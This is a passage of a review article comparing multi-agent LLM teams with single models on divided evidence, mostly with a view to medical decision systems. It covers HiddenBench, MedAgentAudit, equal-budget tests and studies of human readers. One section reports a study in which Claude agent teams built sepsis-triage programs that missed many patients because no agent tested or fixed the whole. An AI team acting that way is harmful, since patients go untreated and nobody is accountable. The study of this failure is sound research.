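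The agents did better when the evidence was only uneven. When one correct answer had three supporting documents and the other had one, the single model tended to drop the answer with less support, while the agents' scores were steadier. This is a little like the POLE case, where one report has to be weighed against several.

### Text, tables and images

Evidence in different modalities may not be as easy to divide among agents as documents are, because each document usually contains a complete answer. *MultiModalQA* (2021) has 29,918 questions about Wikipedia tables and the text and images linked to them, and more than a third require evidence from at least two modalities.

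Anvekar, Rajput and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Information Synthesis in Multimodal Question Answering A Multi-Agent Perspective*, used it to test MAMMQA, a system that works in three stages:

1. An expert agent for each modality extracts relevant facts and notes any gaps, without answering the question.
2. A synthesis agent for each modality receives that expert's notes and the raw data from the other two modalities, and answers the question.
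3. An aggregator compares the three answers and the reasoning behind them, without seeing any raw data. It accepts an answer that two agents share, or a confident answer if the other two agents are unsure. If all three differ, it picks the best-argued one.

MAMMQA therefore keeps the modalities apart only in the first stage. The table compares it with a single model that reasons step by step, with and without written descriptions of the images and tables.

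| Model | Single model | Single model with descriptions | MAMMQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6% | 70.4% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 62.2% | 60.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 33.8% | 61.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 23.2% | 54.0% | 52.1% |

For the larger Qwen model, text descriptions of images and tables raised accuracy by 27.7 points on their own, and MAMMQA added only 6 more. A different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the descriptions, so some of that gain may come from its better vision. Still, much of the apparent benefit of separate agents can come from the descriptions.

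The results by question type don't clearly show that MAMMQA combines modalities better, either. With GPT-4o-mini, it did much better than the single model with descriptions on questions that needed a table and text (81.6% against 69.1%), but slightly worse on those that needed text and an image (59.8% against 61.9%). It also did better on questions that needed only one modality. On a second dataset, ManyModalQA, it beat the best alternative by 4 to 6 points with all four models.

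The published figures from the component tests, which should show what the separate experts contribute, are hard to believe. Replacing the experts with a single general one lowered accuracy in all six comparisons. Four of the drops are exactly 4.20 points, one is 14.20 and one is 24.20. Six separate measurements are very unlikely to produce that pattern, and the table also lists some scores under the wrong model's name. Anvekar and colleagues mention removing the synthesis agents as well, but the table has only one set of reduced scores.

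In another test, withholding the question from the aggregator raised the larger Qwen model's accuracy from 82.1% to 87.6%. Anvekar and colleagues suggest that the aggregator then relied more on the agents' evidence and less on its own expectations. (Their description of the system has the aggregator receiving the question, so it isn't clear which version produced the main results.)

### Facts that nobody mentions

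Dividing evidence can cause serious failures when agents have to decide for themselves what to share. Social psychologists introduced hidden-profile tasks in the 1980s to study how groups share information (*Consilience*, 2026). In these tasks, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong answer, and the right answer becomes clear only when group members pool the facts that each holds alone.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models and called the collection HiddenBench. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency: a hill, a town or a city. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill and that the other two places have shelter or supplies. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't:

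- The river is just below the bridge to the city.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the town.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway up the hill. No single fact is enough.

Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best team, made up of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, while one copy with all the facts reached 98.1%. The researchers selected most of the tasks because GPT-4.1 did well on them with all the facts and badly with only some. This guarantees a large gap before discussion, but discussion could still have closed it.

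To find out where the teams went wrong, Li and colleagues changed how agents shared information on 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents shared information | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Free discussion, with an extra agent summarising each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, then votes | 80.0% | 72.7% |
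| Each agent starts by disclosing everything it knows | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The models could nearly always work out the answer once the facts were shared. Full disclosure at the start is close to how a system with specialists and a governance agent is supposed to work, so the 30.1% figure is mostly evidence against free discussion. A molecular agent that has to fill in a field for POLE status is much less likely to omit the mutation because no other agent mentioned it.

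HiddenBench agents also don't know that their teammates have different information, but a designer can tell specialists exactly what the others lack. On three of the tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy only from 23.3% to 36.7%, and instructing them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Building disclosure into the system worked far better than instructing agents to share.

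*Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On HiddenBench, the model was right 89.7% of the time when it had all the facts. When the facts were divided among agents, their majority vote after discussion was right 24.6% of the time. A separate copy that read the full transcript did about as well (25.6%), and worse than a copy that received no notes (35.9%). The transcript was misleading because it was full of shared facts. The agents had stated only 1.7% of their private facts in full, by a text-matching count that would miss paraphrases.

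The agents had little room to state them, though, because the prompt asked for messages of one or two sentences. Asking the agents to give their evidence before a recommendation raised a transcript reader's accuracy by 30.8 points with Llama but made no clear difference with Qwen.

Later frontier models also seem to overlook the need to share information. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) examined failures in information sharing, emotional intelligence and initiative in models such as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The model had recognised the problem beforehand in only 12% to 20% of these failures. A required report field is a good remedy for that kind of oversight.

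Agents can exchange information actively and still fail to combine it, as they consistently did in the 1,620 experiments of *Silo-Bench* (2026). The HiddenBench tasks need only a short list of facts and a choice between a few options, so they may make the governance agent's job look easier than it is.

### Findings or verdicts

The content of the specialists' messages matters as much as whether they send any. In theory, separate verdicts lose the most when findings matter only in combination. Chu and Shen (2026) tested this in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* with orders and products that had to match on connector, capacity and temperature. One agent saw only the order and the other only the product.

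The team was right in 44 of 60 cases when the agents reported probabilities and software combined them, and in all 60 when the agents' facts went to a final model instead. Better specialists wouldn't have helped, because both Qwen models in the test had calculated their own probabilities correctly and the information was lost in the report format.

Probabilities are enough, as Bayes' rule implies, when the findings are independent given the true state. In another task, three agents each had a private sensor reading and all of them saw the same inspection result. Every agent's probability already includes the inspection, so simply multiplying their odds would count it three times. The correction is to divide by the odds from the shared evidence twice:

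combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × odds₃) / (shared odds)²

Suppose every specialist reads the same patient notes, which on their own imply odds of 0.5, and the specialists report odds of 1, 1 and 0.25 after adding their own evidence. Multiplying the three reports gives odds of 0.25, or a probability of 20%, but this counts the notes three times. Dividing by 0.5² = 0.25 removes the two extra counts and gives odds of 1, or 50%. Chu and Shen's software recovered the exact answer for all 32 possible patterns of readings. A hospital could do the same only if it knew what the shared notes implied on their own.

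Sometimes a designer can make a question divisible by changing what each agent reports. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose one agent has 3, 9 and 12 and another has 5, 7 and 20. If each reports its own second-smallest number, the aggregator receives 9 and 7, but the correct answer is 5. If each reports its two smallest numbers, the aggregator receives 3, 9, 5 and 7 and can find the answer. In Xu and colleagues' system, a planning agent rewrites the instructions this way before the other agents start.

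Their framework separates three places where a divided system can lose accuracy:

share of the ideal score kept = kept by the split × kept by the aggregator × kept by the specialists

If each of the three steps keeps 90%, the system keeps about 73%. Better models can help with two of the steps, but they can't recover information lost in the split, which Xu and colleagues call the "silo effect". Dividing the input helps when it is so long that a single model's accuracy collapses. In their retrieval tests, that happened beyond tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments), but those tests used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o.

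EndoGov's priority rules use the specialists' findings rather than their recommended risk groups, so dividing the evidence among agents loses little when a rule needs only a mutation result and a stage.

### What disappears in the synthesis

A finding can reach the governance agent and still have no effect on the decision. In *MedAgentAudit*, Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses in 3,600 records from six medical agent systems. The cases came from three sets of written questions and three sets about medical images. A language model picked out the facts needed for a correct diagnosis and checked whether they were still in the final conclusion.

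| System | Key facts missing from the conclusion | Accuracy on MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| HealthcareAgent | 11% | 65.6% |
| ReConcile | 36% | 90.3% |
| MedAgents | 48% | 88.2% |
| ColaCare | 51% | 87.4% |
| MDAgents | 53% | 79.4% |
| MAC | 63% | 86.6% |

The missing-fact figures are averages over all the datasets, so they don't correspond exactly to accuracy on MedQA. Even so, the system that kept the most facts was the least accurate on MedQA, and the one that lost the most did well. Two human annotators who classified the failures in the records attributed only 1.7% of them to the loss of key correct information. Many of the missing facts probably made no difference to the answer or had already been used in an earlier step, but a doctor who wanted to check the conclusion would still need them.

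The loss of minority views is harder to measure. Gu and colleagues report that a correct minority gave way to a wrong majority in 24% to 38% of cases, depending on the system, and that a correct minority persuaded the others in only about 0.4% to 2%. The first range is probably much too high, because it matches the systems' error rates almost exactly. On the difficult MedXpertQA questions, ColaCare was wrong 83% of the time, and the audit counted 82% of its cases as a correct minority giving way. That would mean an agent had the right answer nearly every time the team was wrong, which is hard to believe. The human annotators attributed 5.9% of failures to suppressed minority opinions, which is more plausible.

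The systems also left many disagreements unresolved. After the agents' first answers, the auditor listed the important contradictions and inserted them into later prompts to make the agents address them. The share of these contradictions that the final output ignored ranged from 10% for MDAgents to 82% for ReConcile. The ignored share fell from 66% after the first round to 31% after the third, so more discussion did help.

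These systems mostly gave agents different medical roles rather than different evidence. *When Teamwork Fails* is closer to the clinical problem because it tests existing team designs on predicting intensive care deaths from fragmented data in several modalities. It reports serious structural weaknesses in those designs.

Even a governance agent that receives every fact can weigh them badly. Imel and colleagues showed this with 60 new decision problems, each with 12 facts. Five facts supported the right option, three supported a rival and four were irrelevant. In the hardest arrangement, all four agents held the facts supporting the rival, but only one agent held each fact supporting the right option. A final model read all 12 facts, labelled with the agents that had stated them.

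DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 72.8% of the time when labels named the agents holding each fact, and 97.2% of the time without the labels. It had treated a fact with four names beside it as better supported, although the researchers had simply given all four agents the same fact. A governance agent could make this mistake with a doubtful diagnosis in the patient notes if every specialist read the notes and repeated it. Listing each finding once, with its original source, would reduce the risk. But removing the labels lowered Qwen's score by 10.6 points when the widely held facts were the helpful ones.

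Choosing what to keep in a shorter summary is another problem. When space was limited in the same hard arrangement, keeping the facts relevant to the decision did 20 to 32 points worse than keeping those that the fewest agents had mentioned, because the misleading facts were relevant too. But on average, keeping the rarest facts was no better than choosing at random, since a fact that only one agent reports can just as easily be the misleading one. This policy would preserve the decisive finding in a POLE tumour, but it would also preserve a false gene result.

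### Going back to the source

A specialist can't always know what the governance agent will need, and a slide contains far more detail than a report can hold. Chu and Shen used a simple lookup task to test the value of asking. One agent knew an error code, and another held a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no service decisions. Messages were limited to 64 tokens. When the second agent sent as much of the table as it could, the answer was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the first agent sent the code before the second replied, all 100 were right.

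The advantage disappeared when the researchers compressed the table to fit in one message. But with 1,024 entries, the final model received the complete table and found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases, until the researchers let it reason for longer. Asking first led to the right entry in all 25 cases without the extra reasoning.

MAMMQA's aggregator can't query the experts again or recheck the original evidence. When Anvekar and colleagues scrambled the text, MAMMQA's accuracy with the larger Qwen model fell from 67.6% to 5.9%, while the accuracy of the single model with descriptions fell only from 61.5% to 37.5%. They regard this as a sensible refusal to answer from scrambled evidence, and some of the single model's answers may have come from memory. But they acknowledge that later stages can't correct extraction mistakes or recover evidence that the experts missed. Adding irrelevant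 text did little harm, and it reduced MAMMQA's accuracy less than the single model's.

The expert agent in Peng and colleagues' hospital-referral system had the full patient record but still did worse when it received separate reasoning graphs than when the agents had linked them. Access to the source helps only if the governance agent can identify what it needs and requests it. A smaller model, Gemma, never sent the code in 32 of 50 lookup exchanges. Its team got 35 answers right, compared with 37 when the table holder sent what it could without being asked.

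## Comparisons with a single model on an equal budget

A team's extra model calls can raise accuracy regardless of what each agent is allowed to see, because models often do better with more tokens to reason with, and a second reading can catch mistakes in the first. A researcher therefore has to give the single model the same number of tokens, the same tools and the same evidence before attributing a gain to the team's structure.

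### How an unequal budget flatters a team

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, compared one call to a model with a chain of three calls. In the chain, a planner proposes an answer, an executor sees that answer and solves the problem, and a critic reviews the result. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, first for one call and then for three calls to the same model.

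| Model | Exam questions (AGIEval) | Programming (PythonIO) | Logic (LogiQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% → 77.2% | 69.3% → 89.0% | 67.5% → 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.2% → 89.7% | 53.5% → 97.6% | 79.5% → 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% → 93.5% | 99.2% → 99.2% | 84.5% → 85.2% |

GPT-4o may have gained so much from the chain mainly because the chain let it write out its reasoning. Its single answers to the exam questions cost a median of $0.0006, which at the listed price would buy at most 30 tokens of output, so on its own it wrote almost no reasoning. Gemini's cost $0.0112, enough for up to about 1,100 tokens. A fair comparison would have used one GPT-4o call with as many tokens as the whole chain.

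Teams and single models may also have different tools. In *MedAgentBoard*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) asked systems to build predictive models from hospital data. On data from Tongji Hospital in China, a team called OpenManus did this correctly in 41.7% of tasks, and a single model in 8.3%. But the teams had tools for running Python code, while the single model only wrote code from a description of the data. It helps a single agent a lot, too, to be able to run a program and see it fail.

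### Questions that need several steps

Tran and Kiela, whose theoretical argument favours a single model with the complete evidence, also ran one of the most careful equal-budget tests. They used FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue, both of which require linking several facts. The budget was a cap on thinking tokens, the tokens used for reasoning before the final answer. A single agent could use the whole budget in one call, while a team had to divide it among its workers.

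Two of the five kinds of team divided the question, one into ordered steps and the other into subtasks for parallel workers. The other three gave every worker the whole question. Their workers played different roles, debated, or answered separately and had a judge choose among the answers (an ensemble). The table averages accuracy over both sets of questions and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

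| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Ordered steps | Parallel subtasks | Different roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Most teams beat the single agent at 100 tokens, a budget too small for useful reasoning in any design. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent led the best team by three points. By 10,000 tokens, the three designs that gave every worker the whole question had caught up, but the two that divided it were still about three to four points behind. This fits the idea that splitting a problem hurts performance in a way that more computation doesn't fix.

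The budgets were caps that agents didn't have to reach. With a cap of 1,000 on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 220 to 290 visible thinking tokens when it worked alone, depending on which designs got the question right. It wrote about twice as many when it worked in ordered steps, but did better alone.

The two designs also failed on different questions. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 right only as a single agent and 72 right only as a stepwise team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. Sometimes this turned up an answer the single agent had missed, but sometimes the team drifted away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

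Tran and Kiela then damaged the input to see when a team becomes worthwhile. With Qwen3-30B and 1,000 thinking tokens, the stepwise team overtook the single agent when the researchers masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, but not when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics. The results therefore support using a team for corrupted patient records more than for cluttered ones, at least with inputs of this length.

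### Six tasks and four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six multi-step tasks that require tools. They used up to nine models per task, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 260 combinations of model, task and design. They report matching total reasoning between the single agent and the teams, at an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt.

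The table shows average success rates for the single agent and for two kinds of team whose workers never message each other. In one, a collector only joins the workers' answers, while in the other, a coordinator assigns the work, checks their answers and can run further rounds.

| Task | Single agent | Workers with a collector | Workers with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
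| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Among these comparisons, the one on financial analysis gives the strongest evidence for teams. The single agent worked through news and company filings one after another and made little progress with any of them. In the coordinated team, one agent covered regulation and news, another covered the filings, a third assessed the effect on the business, and the coordinator combined their findings. This team resembles a medical team with one specialist per modality, because the agents gather different evidence that they can mostly interpret separately.

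In the planning game, by contrast, a single agent did better than the team. To craft a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished. The team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the first two jobs involved very little work. The messages between them used up tokens that the agents needed for planning.

The budgets may not have been equal. On the first four tasks in the table, the single agent and the coordinated team had nearly identical average success rates (46.6% and 46.3%). Yet on the study's measure of success per 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored 67.7 and the coordinated team 21.5, which implies that the team used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps the researchers matched the tokens used for reasoning but not those used for messages between agents. If so, the teams had the larger budget and still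 did no better than the single agent on most tasks.

Communication also becomes expensive as teams grow. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns that teams of *n* agents took:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. The best team size depends on the work and on what the designer wants to save. On web-development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, though total token use kept rising as the team grew.

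### How errors grow with and without a coordinator

In the study by Kim and colleagues, uncoordinated teams amplified errors 17.2 times, teams that debated 7.8 times, and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already failed on more than half of the first four tasks.

The error amplification figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The ratio of failure rates is far smaller, about 1.1 to 1.3 according to Kim and colleagues. On the first four tasks, the average failure rate was 53.4% for the single agent, 63.0% for uncoordinated teams and 53.7% for teams with a coordinator, which gives ratios of 1.18 and 1.01. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own in the statistical model that predicts success from all the measurements.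 The figure of 17.2 for uncoordinated teams is also a little odd, since Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures for these teams, which don't coordinate.

More detailed counts suggest that a coordinator helps agents keep track of what has been established and avoid contradictions. Agents forgot or ignored something already established in 24.1% of cases in uncoordinated teams and 8.3% in coordinated ones. Contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. Misunderstandings and clashes over who does what were most common in coordinated teams whose workers could also message each other, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in coordinated teams without such messaging.

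For a medical system, the useful comparison is between the collector and the coordinator. Both designs isolate the workers from one another, so the difference comes mainly from how their reports are handled and from any further rounds. A system like EndoGov, whose governance agent compares reports, is closer to the coordinated design. These results support having such an agent, but they don't support isolating the specialists. The debating teams had a slightly higher average success rate on the first four tasks (47.7%) than the coordinated ones.

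### Medical images and patient records

*MedAgentBoard* is closer to the clinical problem because it includes medical images and hospital records and compares teams against both single language models and older, purpose-built models. Zhu and colleagues sampled 200 cases for most tests. The table shows the best result of each type, with accuracy in the first three rows and AUC in the last two.

| Test | Purpose-built model | Single language model | Team |
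|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about pathology images (PathVQA) | 91.4% | 74.5% | 75.9% |
| Questions about radiology images (VQA-RAD) | 89.1% | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 36.6% | 89.9% | 85.3% |
| Death in hospital (MIMIC-IV records) | 0.943 | 0.860 | 0.829 |
| Readmission within 30 days (MIMIC-IV records) | 0.825 | 0.739 | 0.689 |

Zhu and colleagues don't report matching the number of tokens used by the team and the single model. But on the first three tests, the best single-model result came from self-consistency, in which the model reasons through a question several times and takes the most common answer. This gives the single model some of the extra computation that a team uses. The team scored clearly higher on the radiology questions, clearly lower on the exam questions and about the same on pathology.

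On the hospital records, the teams ran mostly on DeepSeek-V3, while the best single models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3 alone had an AUC of 0.769 for predicting death. The best team, ColaCare, improved on that base model by about six points, but it used several model calls instead of one. A hospital could have got a bigger improvement by switching to GPT-4o.

The choice of team also matters. On the pathology questions, the team called ReConcile scored 49.0%, while a single model with no special prompting scored 66.9%.

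The purpose-built models did much better on everything except the exam questions. For images, these were models trained on pictures paired with questions and answers, and each reads the picture and the question together. The result favours training on the right kind of evidence, which a designer can do with or without separate agents, since an image specialist in a team could be such a model. Because these teams mostly divide roles rather than evidence, the benchmark barely tests giving each modality to its own agent.

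### One specialist for each kind of data

The closest comparison to one agent per modality is a simulated Mars mission, although all its evidence is text and numbers. In *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration*, Sanabria (2026) wrote a program that generated 100 rover scenarios. In each, the system has to decide whether the rover should proceed, pause, take another route or wait for human review.

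Four specialists covered the rover's instrument readings, the terrain, the risks and the mission plan. Each received only the fields relevant to its role. An orchestrator then made the decision using their reports and the full scenario. The single agent received the full scenario and decided directly. Both systems ran each scenario five times.

| | GPT-4o, single | GPT-4o, team | GPT-5.5, single | GPT-5.5, team |
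|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 81.0% | 73.4% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| Tokens per decision | 458 | 2,273 | 548 | 3,160 |
| Seconds per decision | 2.3 | 11.8 | 6.1 | 35.6 |
| Hazards reported that were not on the answer list | 1.5 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

The team of agents had the larger budget, using five to six times as many tokens and taking five to six times as long as the single model. Its decisions were somewhat worse with both models, but neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The increase in tokens and time is the best-supported finding, though it was expected from the design. A hospital preparing for a weekly team meeting could easily wait 36 seconds per patient, but an emergency department reading a stream of scans might not want to.

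The orchestrator had all the information the single agent had, so missing information can't explain the team's results. The specialists' reports seem to have distracted it. Each specialist listed the hazards it could see, and the orchestrator tended to pass them all on. Some of the extra hazards were reasonable observations that the answer list omitted, so the problem is smaller than the last row suggests. Sanabria suggests that an orchestrator with stricter rules about evidence might do better.

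Removing only the terrain agent from the GPT-4o team lowered accuracy to 66.6%, and removing only the mission planner lowered it to 68.4%. Removing only the risk agent raised accuracy slightly, to 75.8%, though this could be chance. A designer therefore can't assume that every specialist improves accuracy.

The benchmark shows that dividing compact evidence among specialists can waste money, but its scenarios are synthetic and short, and the same author's program decided which answers were correct. More importantly, it doesn't single out scenarios in which one decisive finding contradicts the rest, so it can't show whether separation would protect a finding like a POLE mutation. None of the other budget comparisons tests this either.

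### Problems that nobody owns

Dividing a job among several agents can affect responsibility as well as accuracy. An agent working alone is responsible for the whole result, but in a team, each agent can do its own part properly while no agent deals with a problem in the whole. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied this with five of Anthropic's Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for it to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program can do both, so the agents have to choose between missing cases and overspending. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, which means the budget covers treatment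 for at most 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 of the 100 have sepsis.

Either one agent built the program alone, or a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much smaller a share of sepsis cases the team's program caught than the single agent's. It also shows the gap in safety scores on a second task, building a news recommender, where the score was the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

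| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12–17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12–17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12–17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12–17 |

These gaps reflect a choice more than an ability, because a program that misses more cases also saves more money. The budgets weren't matched, but a lack of computation probably doesn't explain why a team of nine did worse than one of its members.

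To find out what went wrong, Srinivasan and colleagues used a language model to check the agents' logs for whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. On average across the models, the single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than the team's, and the gap fell to 4 points after adjusting for these three behaviours. The model checking the logs had to quote evidence for each judgement, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased it. On the recommender task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently only for Opus 4.7.

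A group chat didn't reliably help, and neither did reviews of each programmer's work, even when the reviewers were told to think about safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, though less consistently with some models. A written safety specification from the manager added 15 points by itself, apparently by making the programmers more cautious, since it didn't lead them to test more. Combining the safety lead with the specification added 32 points and was the most reliable remedy on both tasks.

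These agents were writing parts of a program, not reading different modalities, so the size of the effect may not carry over, though the mechanism plausibly could. A pathology agent that fills in its form correctly has done its job, even if the case as a whole makes no sense. The governance agent is the natural choice to handle that problem, but if it only applies rules to the forms it receives, it has neither the responsibility to check the whole case nor the power to reopen a specialist's report. The experiment suggests that its instructions should give it both.

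### Whether stronger models still need a team

In Barrak's results, three calls helped GPT-4o a great deal but barely helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already close to the maximum on two of the three tests. Kim and colleagues argue more generally that once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tends to make performance worse.

The threshold is at best a rough guide. On financial analysis, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone, just above the threshold, but 79% in a coordinated team. On the command-line tasks, single agents averaged 34.4%, well below it, yet adding a coordinator lowered performance. The statistical support is also weaker than it appears. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but the term that represents shrinking returns from extra agents doesn't clearly survive either of their corrections. The result that survives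 both is that all designs do better on tasks where a single agent does well.

The results on multi-step questions point the other way. At 5,000 thinking tokens, debate was about two points behind the single agent with Qwen3-30B and four behind with the DeepSeek model, averaged over the two sets of questions. It was about one point ahead with Gemini 2.5 Flash and nearly three ahead with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's tendency to stop thinking early when it works alone may partly explain these leads. On MuSiQue, debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%, but the single agent reached 45.5%, closing most of the gap, when Tran and Kiela told it to consider several interpretations before answering.

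None of these equal-budget tests includes the models that led the field in late 2026. A newer result comes from Microsoft, whose diagnostic system coordinates several AI personas that discuss a patient's file. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of complex cases, compared with 22% to 36% for general physicians. He attributes most of the gain to the underlying language models rather than to the coordination, but gives no score for a model working alone. The gap between the system and the physicians doesn't show how much the coordination adds, since a single model might have beaten them by nearly as much. To measure that, Microsoft would have to run the same model alone on the same cases, with the same number of tokens and the same freedom to ask for more information.

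## Evidence from human specialists and hospital trials

The choice between separate and shared judgement predates AI agents. A radiologist can read a scan with or without the patient's history, and a fingerprint examiner can compare two prints with or without knowing that the suspect has confessed. Researchers have tested both situations, and the two fields reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether specialists should have the extra information.

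### Scans with and without the patient's history

*Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 articles in which the same readers interpreted the same tests twice, once with clinical information and once without. The information made readings more accurate overall and never significantly reduced accuracy.

In some of the articles, sensitivity (the share of people with a disease whom the test identifies) rose without loss of specificity (the share of people without it whom the test clears). Specificity should have fallen if the information had merely made readers quicker to report disease, so these readers seem to have become better at telling sick and healthy patients apart. The benefit was smaller in the ten articles that used real clinical information than in the six that used invented but plausible information.

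Newer reviews mostly agree. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, included 16 studies of accuracy, of which two found no change. Three reported both sensitivity and specificity:

| Scans | What the readers learned | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot X-rays | Where the foot hurt | 67% → 73% | 93% → 94% |
| CT scans of the head | That the referring doctor suspected a stroke | 38% → 52% | 89% → 96% |
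| Chest X-rays | A history that suggested the abnormality | 38% → 84% | Seemed to fall |

Neither increase in specificity was statistically significant. The stroke study also compared different groups of patients, and doctors may have mentioned a stroke more often when it was severe enough to show on the scan. In the chest X-ray study, which used only seven cases, the history had suggested all nine of the false findings.

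Two other studies in the review show that a misleading history can make readings less accurate. In one, radiologists saw more signs of a lung infection on ambiguous but normal X-rays of children when the history suggested that infection. In the other, readers changed 19 of 100 CT reports after seeing the doctor's request. Most changes made the report more accurate, but the request was wrong in five cases, and three of those reports became less accurate.

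In a later review by Kehn Yapp and colleagues, described in Radiology Business, 15 of 22 studies favoured giving radiologists the patient's history. Less experienced radiologists may benefit more. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, a trainee gained more from the information than two experienced radiologists did, though three readers are too few to be sure.

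### Whether the better reading improves the decision

These studies score each reading by itself, but a governance agent also receives the other evidence. A radiologist who has read the notes may write a more accurate report simply by including information that the governance agent already has.

*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) tested this on women with breast symptoms. Radiologists read each ultrasound scan with or without the woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray) on view. The AUC for the ultrasound readings alone was 4.6% higher when the mammogram was on view. The difference in accuracy was much smaller when the researchers combined each kind of ultrasound reading with the mammogram. Most of the apparent gain had come from the mammogram, which the final decision would have used anyway.

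This is the closest human equivalent of the sealed and shared conditions in the experiment that would isolate the effect of separation. It suggests that Loy and Irwig's result is a good reason to give the patient's history to a radiologist whose report will stand alone, but a much weaker reason to give it to a specialist agent that reports to a governance agent.

### Fingerprints and misleading stories

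In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to an innocent man, and several other examiners confirmed the match. Dror, Charlton and Péron used this mistake to test five experienced examiners in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006). Each examiner had agreed to be tested at some point within a year, without knowing when.

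For each of five examiners, the researchers found a different pair of prints that the examiner had declared a definite match about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then showed each examiner their own pair, said that it was the FBI's mistaken match, and asked for a judgement based only on the prints. One examiner again called the prints a match, three said they definitely didn't match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

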